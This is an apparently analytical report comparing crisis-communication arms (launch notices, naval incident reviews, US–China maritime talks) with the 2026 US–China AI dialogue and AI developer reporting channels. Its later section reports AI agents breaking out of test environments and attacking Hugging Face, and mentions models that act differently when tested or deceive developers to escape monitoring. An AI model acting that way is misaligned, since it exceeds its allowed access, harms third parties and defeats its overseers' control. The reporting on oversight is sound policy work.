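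A May 1988 agreement requires each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. This is meant to prevent one side from mistaking a test for an attack. The agreement is separate from New START, so that treaty's suspension and expiry did not end it.

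Russia chose to keep the 1988 agreement going in 2023. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said in June that New START notices would stop but that Russia would maintain the 1988 procedures, which would preserve "a certain level of transparency and predictability", as quoted by China Daily. This left much less information than before, because the 1988 agreement covers launches but not where missiles are based or how many a country has deployed. Isachenkov reports in *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* that Ryabkov would not say whether the agreement covered every test that New START had required Russia to announce.

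Neither government seems to have publicly confirmed that the notices continued after February 2026. On the day New START expired, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* quoted Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, urging both sides to continue the exchange. His appeal suggests he thought the practice might be at risk, but it isn't evidence that it has stopped. The two countries were most likely still exchanging notices at the end of 2026, because both continue to test missiles and a false alarm could be disastrous for either.

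### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The fourth arrangement is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. By the early 1970s American and Soviet crews were harassing each other on the high seas, and a misjudged manoeuvre might have started a fight that neither government wanted. The agreement sets rules for how the two countries' ships and aircraft should behave near each other outside territorial waters, and it requires an annual meeting to review how well both sides have followed them.

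The agreement has no permanent commissioners. Delegations from the two navies attend the annual review, and between reviews each side can complain through the other's naval attaché. The relevant information mostly concerns particular encounters, such as how close an aircraft came to a ship. The navies have no scheduled exchange of data like New START's.

The practice nearly broke down before the review of May 1980. The USS Harlan County had gone to the Barents Sea that spring to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and reported two more incidents later that month. Officials in Washington, already angry about Afghanistan, considered postponing the Moscow review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*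 (Winkler, 2022) describes how a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked them out of it.

Cifrino argued that if the United States postponed the meeting, the Soviets could claim that it had breached the agreement and demand a renegotiation. Cifrino also argued that the Harlan County incidents were a reason to attend, because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation was in Moscow two weeks later. Russia faced a similar choice before the Cairo session in 2022, when it had its own complaint about inspections to raise, but it stayed away.

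The Americans showed their displeasure over the invasion of Afghanistan by cutting back the social programme. In the Soviet Union they declined lavish entertainment outside Moscow, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When the Soviets visited in 1981, they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia, whereas in 1979 they had toured New York and Newport. The reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were still cordial. The Americans had shown disapproval with little sacrifice and without losing the meeting, and India could presumably have done the same in 2016.

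John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, gave the best evidence that the reviews changed behaviour. He said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The United States had also changed its own procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached their bombers. Lehman praised the reviews even though his administration rarely praised agreements with Moscow. The Standing Consultative Commission, by contrast, was settling almost nothing at the time.

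The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article, and Winkler's account supports that description. The reviews attracted little publicity, so neither navy had to defend a concession in public. Officers on both sides also shared a professional interest in avoiding collisions. However, the agreement covered only the behaviour of crews, and neither government had to give up a weapon or a mission to comply with it.

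The reviews also continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though the US Navy ended its regular contacts with the Russian navy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *US And Russia Reaffirm Cold War Pact To Avert Risk Of War*. Close encounters were becoming more common again. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said the 2016 meeting had served to tell the Russians that such behaviour was "just not helpful", as quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016).

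By then the reviews may have been less effective than in Lehman's day. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* argues that the US Navy made too little use of the agreement and only condemned each Russian manoeuvre as "unsafe and unprofessional". If that is right, the navies still met but no longer settled much, like the Standing Consultative Commission in the early 1980s.

American and Russian delegations held a naval review in Washington on 18 July 2019, according to the US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). DefenseMirror's *U.S., Russian Navies Discuss Air, Naval Interceptions* reports that they missed 2020 because of the pandemic. They met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, and no later review is publicly known. High-level military contacts stopped that autumn, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The two countries agreed in Abu Dhabi on 5 February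 2026 to restore those contacts, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). It is unclear whether the naval reviews have also resumed.

### Ranking the four

The table ranks the arrangements by how much of their work they kept doing through crises, using the four measures of survival.

| Arrangement | Still in force | Still meets | Data still flow | Still settles questions |
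|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | Through the 1980s and after Crimea; no known review since May 2021 | Complaints through attachés and reviews; present use unclear | Yes in the 1980s; less clearly after 2014 |
| 2. Risk Reduction Centers and launch notices | Yes | Present practice unclear | Launch notices continued in 2023; unconfirmed since February 2026 | Not their purpose |
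| 3. Standing Consultative Commission | No, since June 2002 | 55 sessions by August 1997 | Dismantling notices, while it existed | Mostly yes in the 1970s; very little from 1981 to 1985 |
| 4. New START's commission | No, since February 2026 | Not after 2021 | Stopped by March 2023 | Did not settle the inspection dispute |

The Incidents at Sea Agreement ranks first because its reviews survived both the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Russia's annexation of Crimea and, at their best, changed how crews behaved. The launch notices would rank first if the only test were what still worked at the end of 2026, since they are the one exchange that Russia deliberately kept when it abandoned the others. The Standing Consultative Commission could also rank second because it did harder work than the Centers, but it never faced a crisis as severe as the war in Ukraine.

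New START's commission clearly ranks last at surviving crises, although it had the most data, the only inspections and the strictest rule about calling a meeting. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the commission had a short life and faced a major European war in its twelfth year. In the Standing Consultative Commission's twelfth year, 1985, officials in Washington wanted to scrap it, but the Commissioners still met.

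## American and Chinese consultations, from naval safety to AI incidents

American and Soviet officers continued their annual reviews of naval incidents after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China has been much more willing to withdraw from similar talks with the United States, although both countries want to keep their ships and aircraft from colliding. This record matters for AI because Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to open an AI dialogue and an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI events.

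### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

The American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. It provides for an annual meeting on safety at sea, with working groups and special meetings for particular concerns. Unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it contained no rules for how crews should behave. The two militaries added voluntary rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015.

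The first annual meeting took place in July 1998. China suspended most military contacts after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, and the second annual meeting did not take place until 2000.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days. The agreement was meant to prevent such accidents, but it had no one on duty to respond when one happened. The US ambassador struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to take a call, and diplomats later ended the standoff with an American letter of regret.

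The two militaries did hold a special meeting under the agreement, in Guam in September 2001, to discuss how to avoid another collision. They held another in August 2009, after Chinese vessels had harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable that March. Both meetings took place more than five months after the incident, so the officers could still learn from it but were far too late to ease the immediate tensions.

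Disputes over Taiwan have caused the most serious interruptions. China broke off military contacts in October 2008 and January 2010, each time after Washington announced arms sales to the island. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings, and suspended cooperation on five other issues, among them climate change and illegal drugs.

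In December 2020 Chinese officers missed a scheduled video session over a dispute unrelated to Taiwan. The American commander in the Pacific accused China of not honouring its agreements, and China replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. A standing secretariat might have settled this dispute, but the agreement does not provide for one.

The break after Pelosi's visit left the two militaries without a maritime meeting from December 2021 to April 2024. In October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft over two years, more than in the previous decade. The cancellation can't have started the rise, because the count begins almost a year before it. American officials reported far fewer intercepts after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 and agreed to resume military talks. This improvement came before the maritime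 officers met again, which suggests that orders from Beijing mattered more than anything the officers discussed.

The officers met in Honolulu in April 2024 and twice more in 2025, in Shanghai and Hawaii. It is unclear whether they have met in 2026. In September of that year, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Neither government seems to have announced a signing since.

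### Why China withdraws from a safety meeting

China loses very little by cancelling the meeting. The agreement does not require regular data sharing, so nothing else stops, and China can resume the talks whenever it likes. The cancellation is also easy to announce, and foreign governments notice it.

The United States needs the meeting more than China does. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near the American mainland. China mainly objects to the patrols themselves, and a meeting that makes them safer also makes them easier to continue. Some American officials say China sees the meeting as a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. The Soviet Navy had more reason than China to attend its reviews, because its ships and bombers faced American manoeuvres all over the world.

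American officials may have made the problem worse by asking for the talks so often. Each request showed Beijing that Washington valued the talks and would mind losing them. A government that wants a safety channel cannot easily hide its interest in one.

In August 2022 China cancelled talks with the United States while firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan. The two militaries then had less contact just as they were operating closer together. One could defend cancelling talks as a safer form of protest than a show of force, but in this case it did not replace one.

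### One session in Geneva, then two years of nothing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and never held a second session in that format. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade.

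The mismatch is probably only part of the explanation. China used the session to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, and better-matched delegations would have faced the same objection. Still, Biden and Xi affirmed in November of that year that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's, so the statement needed little negotiation.

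Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses. The company shared the model with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, but later began to worry that US firms could build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. China's position was something like Pakistan's on the Chenab, where India is upstream and can see a flood first.

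Donald Trump and Xi then agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, but they published almost nothing about it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and new boards of trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

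### The September agreement in two versions

The dialogue began as part of the trade talks. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence, despite the headline. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed the system at that meeting and left export controls on chips out of the proposal.

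Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round. That description is accurate, but it restarts the count and omits the earlier Geneva talks. The Indus Commissioners, by contrast, numbered their meetings in one series from 1961 to 2022, so anyone could see when the next one was late.

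Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI side by side. They match closely, but not completely:

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
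| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text uses only "AI". Although the difference is probably harmless, researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official who read the American text literally could conclude that an accident with an ordinary model needn't be reported.

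The difference over dates matters more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Neither text gives a date for any session after November, so neither creates a duty to keep meeting.

The AI dialogue is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, after police cooperation on drugs and before two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

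### Bessent's account and the missing November session

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises three things the US side expected from it:

- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release
- an exchange on how to keep human judgment in command of the technology
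- a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models

China's published summary includes only the channel and the general exchange of views. Bessent may have been describing private discussions between the two delegations, or only what Washington hoped for. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a separate date for the AI talks as of 17 November.

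Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Xinhua mentions no session of the AI dialogue and no progress on the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua does not mention this agreement, so it is hard to know whether it goes beyond the phrase itself.

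Neither government seems to have announced a separate November session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or discussed AI during the trade talks as they did in September. The White House could also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But no published evidence shows that AI specialists met, or that a meeting produced a document or a working channel. The dialogue most likely missed its first deadline, at least in the form one would expect from the September texts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials another chance.

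### The AI channel beside the Indus Commission

Measured against the Permanent Indus Commission, the AI arrangement is still mostly a statement of intent.

| Feature | Permanent Indus Commission | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Named posts | One permanent Commissioner on each side | Undisclosed; Bessent and He led the September talks |
| Meeting duty | Once a year, and when either Commissioner asks | One further exchange, due in or by November 2026 |
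| Data schedule | Monthly river data, within three months | Absent from both texts |
| Urgent warnings | Flood information "as far in advance as practicable" | Agreed in principle; threshold and content undisclosed |
| Joint report | One report a year to both governments | Absent; each government published its own summary |
| Dispute steps | Neutral Expert, negotiators, Court of Arbitration | Absent |
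| Exit rule | Only a new treaty can end it | Absent; either side could apparently stop at any time |

Some of these gaps may exist only in the public record. The two governments might already have exchanged telephone numbers and a list of reportable incidents, and they would have good reason not to publish either. They would have less obvious reason to hide a meeting schedule, and both would probably have wanted to announce an agreement to meet every six months.

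Neither country has yet accepted an obligation specific enough to argue about, so the missing steps for resolving disputes matter least for now. The missing posts matter most, because an alert sent at night is of little use unless it reaches someone with authority to answer it.

Placing AI under the trade talks has advantages, since Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and the trade teams meet often. The danger is linkage, because the same people negotiate tariffs, rare earths and AI. The trade truce expires in January 2027 unless the two sides renew it, and if the trade talks broke down, AI officials would have no separate meeting to attend.

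### The case for a habit of talking

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and a recent accident shows why. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

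If the service had been Chinese, Chinese security staff would have seen a leading American company's software break into a government system, and they would have had no easy way to tell an accident from espionage. The United States could use the channel to explain, but a government caught spying would send the same explanation. China would have some reason to believe it if earlier reports had turned out to be true, or if an official in Beijing had spent two years discussing test failures with the American now on the line.

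According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China share no criteria for when an incident deserves a notice, and no common idea of how to respond to one. A telephone line does not fix that, so officials have to work through examples beforehand.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest dialogue. Technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce particular risks, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. They would also contact each other between sessions about anything urgent. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose treating the talks as a negotiation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain AI development in both countries. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

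MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about where to start, since neither side could yet check whether the other was respecting a limit. At an October event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also rejected arms control as a model for now, partly because the necessary data do not exist. But although an exchange without commitments is easy to accept, it is also easy to abandon. China could drop it after the next arms sale to Taiwan without breaking a promise.

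### Leakage, delay and symbolic talks

The strongest reason for dialogue is that it reveals what the other side is doing, which is also a reason to be careful. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, argues that dialogue lets the United States see where China is going with AI, and where it is succeeding or failing. Without it, Chu adds, Washington would have no chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would be right to wonder how the United States might use an honest incident report, and American officials would have the same worry about reports they gave China.

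Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would avoid most leaks. The main value of selective sharing would be to give the two sides practice at discussing incidents, since both governments can get public information without a special channel.

Delay may be the harder problem. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary, even though a line existed. An AI agent can copy itself or attack another system within hours, so an alert that needs a senior leader's approval could easily arrive too late. Alerts also depend on developers telling their government about incidents.

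There is a fair chance that the talks will be mostly symbolic. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The officials in charge are economic negotiators, but the topics that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes need engineers. These include how to build test environments that actually contain a model, and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. MacCarthy and Schonander also mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. His presence would give the meeting authority, but it could repeat the Geneva mismatch unless specialists came too.

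Both sides seem to need warnings from each other more than they did in 2024. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that leading Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Chinese developers release most of their models openly, so anyone can download and modify them, and nobody can recall them if a dangerous flaw is found. American officials would want to hear about such a flaw before the release. If the two countries are finding dangerous abilities at about the same time, their relationship is more like that of two navies in the same sea than that of India and Pakistan on a river.

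Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. This is mildly encouraging, though summit statements survive tensions more easily than working meetings do. Taiwan would be a more serious test. In the same conversation, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. China's September list puts the AI dialogue alongside cooperation on drugs and law enforcement, both of which China suspended over Taiwan in 2022.

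## Channels between AI developers and governments today

Washington and Beijing can share through their incident channel only what developers have told officials in their own countries. By the end of 2026, developers had an agreement among themselves, testing arrangements with two governments, reporting duties in the European Union and California, and a new international declaration. Yet in the year's best-known incident, which occurred in July, the company that had been attacked went to its local police before it knew whose AI was responsible.

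### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' own channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that started in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three subjects:

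- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats to models, such as attempts to steal or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously

Dangerous capabilities are the closest equivalent to a flood upstream, and also what a company has most reason to keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members have shared all three kinds of information, but its examples are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. Members may well have found these easier to share.

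A member of the Frontier Model Forum may use what it learns under the sharing agreement only for listed purposes, such as testing its own models or improving its defences. This makes sharing less risky, because a rival that used a warning to build a better product would presumably break the agreement. The text of the agreement isn't public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complains, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would enforce the rules or what a member has to do to leave.

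The Forum also has not published a timetable for sharing. If a member sends nothing for three months, the others may not know whether it found nothing or withheld its findings. Pakistan has the same difficulty when India sends no flood warning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. The Forum wants near misses to be shared voluntarily, and warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. That worry is reasonable, but voluntary sharing would also suit the Forum's members, who would decide how much to tell officials about their near misses. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

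### Government testing by CAISI and AISI

CAISI, the American testing body, has agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024 and CAISI has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced the other three in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent.)

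The developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Experts from other agencies can join the testing. This access reveals much more than anything the Indus Commissioners exchange. But CAISI tests when a developer has a model to test, not on fixed dates, and any changes the developer makes afterwards are voluntary. No law requires the companies to take part, so they could presumably stop.

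CAISI looks less permanent than its agreements. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

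Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House might bring CAISI money and influence. Those ties could also make it easier for politicians to suppress an awkward result. The government has also been secretive about a voluntary federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House finalised it in August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

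Britain's AISI has more money and a steadier record of publishing, but it also depends on the companies' consent. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September the White House asked for an American review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that AISI had gone without an Anthropic model.

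The US government had some reason to want its own testers to go first, since a new model's weaknesses are sensitive. But Britain had no treaty to cite in response, and the episode shows how easily a government can interrupt a domestic developer's dealings with a foreign government, even a close ally.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Two laws replace consent with an obligation. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It applies wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this phrase into deadlines for a first report:

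| Incident | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report need not explain the cause, which partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each new model, and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds it.

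California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Large developers that break the law face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

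Of the current channels, these quarterly summaries and the EU's six-monthly updates come closest to a scheduled exchange. In both cases, companies send information to government, and the officials who receive it don't have to provide anything in return. A developer in California learns about its rivals' incidents only from an anonymised annual summary, which the Office will start publishing in 2027.

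The California definition is also narrow. Loss of control over a model, or theft of one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could fall outside all of these categories.

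### The Paris Call and the White House accord

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day by the Netherlands, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not the omission.

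According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although Bessent joined the discussions.

The signatories of the Paris Call promise to publish evaluation results that are not sensitive, and to share timely information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control. Their promises cover warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. They have not agreed how to do this, only that there is value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The declaration sets no date for another meeting and names nobody to receive an alert. CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, but the Paris Call is the only one of these channels that proposes to connect rival companies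 and several governments.

On 29 September Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's own board. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump said a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort, but that the administration announced no means of enforcement.

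The table leaves out the White House accord, because it doesn't require the companies to tell the government or each other anything.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | How often | Binding? | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six US companies | Flaws, threats, dangerous capabilities | No published schedule | Voluntary; text not public | Presumably any member |
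| CAISI agreements | CAISI and five developers | Models for testing; results | As new models appear | Voluntary | Apparently either side |
| AISI testing | AISI and willing developers | Models for testing; results | As new models appear | Voluntary | Either side |
| EU AI Act and code | Companies offering the most capable models in the EU | Incidents, reports on models | Within days of an incident; model updates about every six months | The Act is; the code is voluntary | A company can leave the code, but escapes the Act only by leaving the EU market |
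| SB 53 | Frontier developers covered by the law | Incidents, summaries of internal risk | Within 15 days or 24 hours; summaries about every three months | Yes | No developer it covers |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list | Incidents, warning signs, evaluation results | No schedule | No | Any signatory |

### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to its local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. By 23 July the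 White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*).

So for at least part of that time, the victim treated an AI accident as an ordinary crime. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies' agreement did not entitle it to a warning. CAISI had a testing agreement with OpenAI, but testing a model is different from monitoring what it does inside the company. This incident did little damage, but if the target had been a power company in another country, the five days between the victim's announcement and the developer's would have been a long time for its government to wonder who was attacking.

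On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The Forum wants its members to share such near misses voluntarily, but OpenAI could hardly have warned its rivals about a danger it had not recognised. Duball, citing the New York Times, adds that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months earlier and the company had ignored them. If so, the information existed but never left the company.

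Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). CBS News called an incident at Anthropic the fourth of its kind. Publicity may have prompted these disclosures more than any agreement did, because companies that had found something similar now knew that hiding it would look worse. They had probably also started looking harder for such incidents. When companies disclose incidents by press release, governments all find out at once, with no time to prepare.

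The European Commission followed up slowly. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

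Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The companies would have a serious case, since the models were being tested and the exemption exists to let laboratories experiment freely. However, the same clause excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. Its drafters were probably thinking of deliberate trials with the public, not accidents, but a model that has entered another company's systems is plainly acting in the real world. If the exemption does apply, Europe's binding duty to report will not cover some of the accidents that other governments would most want to hear about.

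OpenAI also faces a class action in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs allege that the breach violated California's computer-fraud law and that the models' autonomy is no defence. A lawsuit like this may make developers more careful, but it gives their lawyers a reason to delay or shorten the next warning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

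The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

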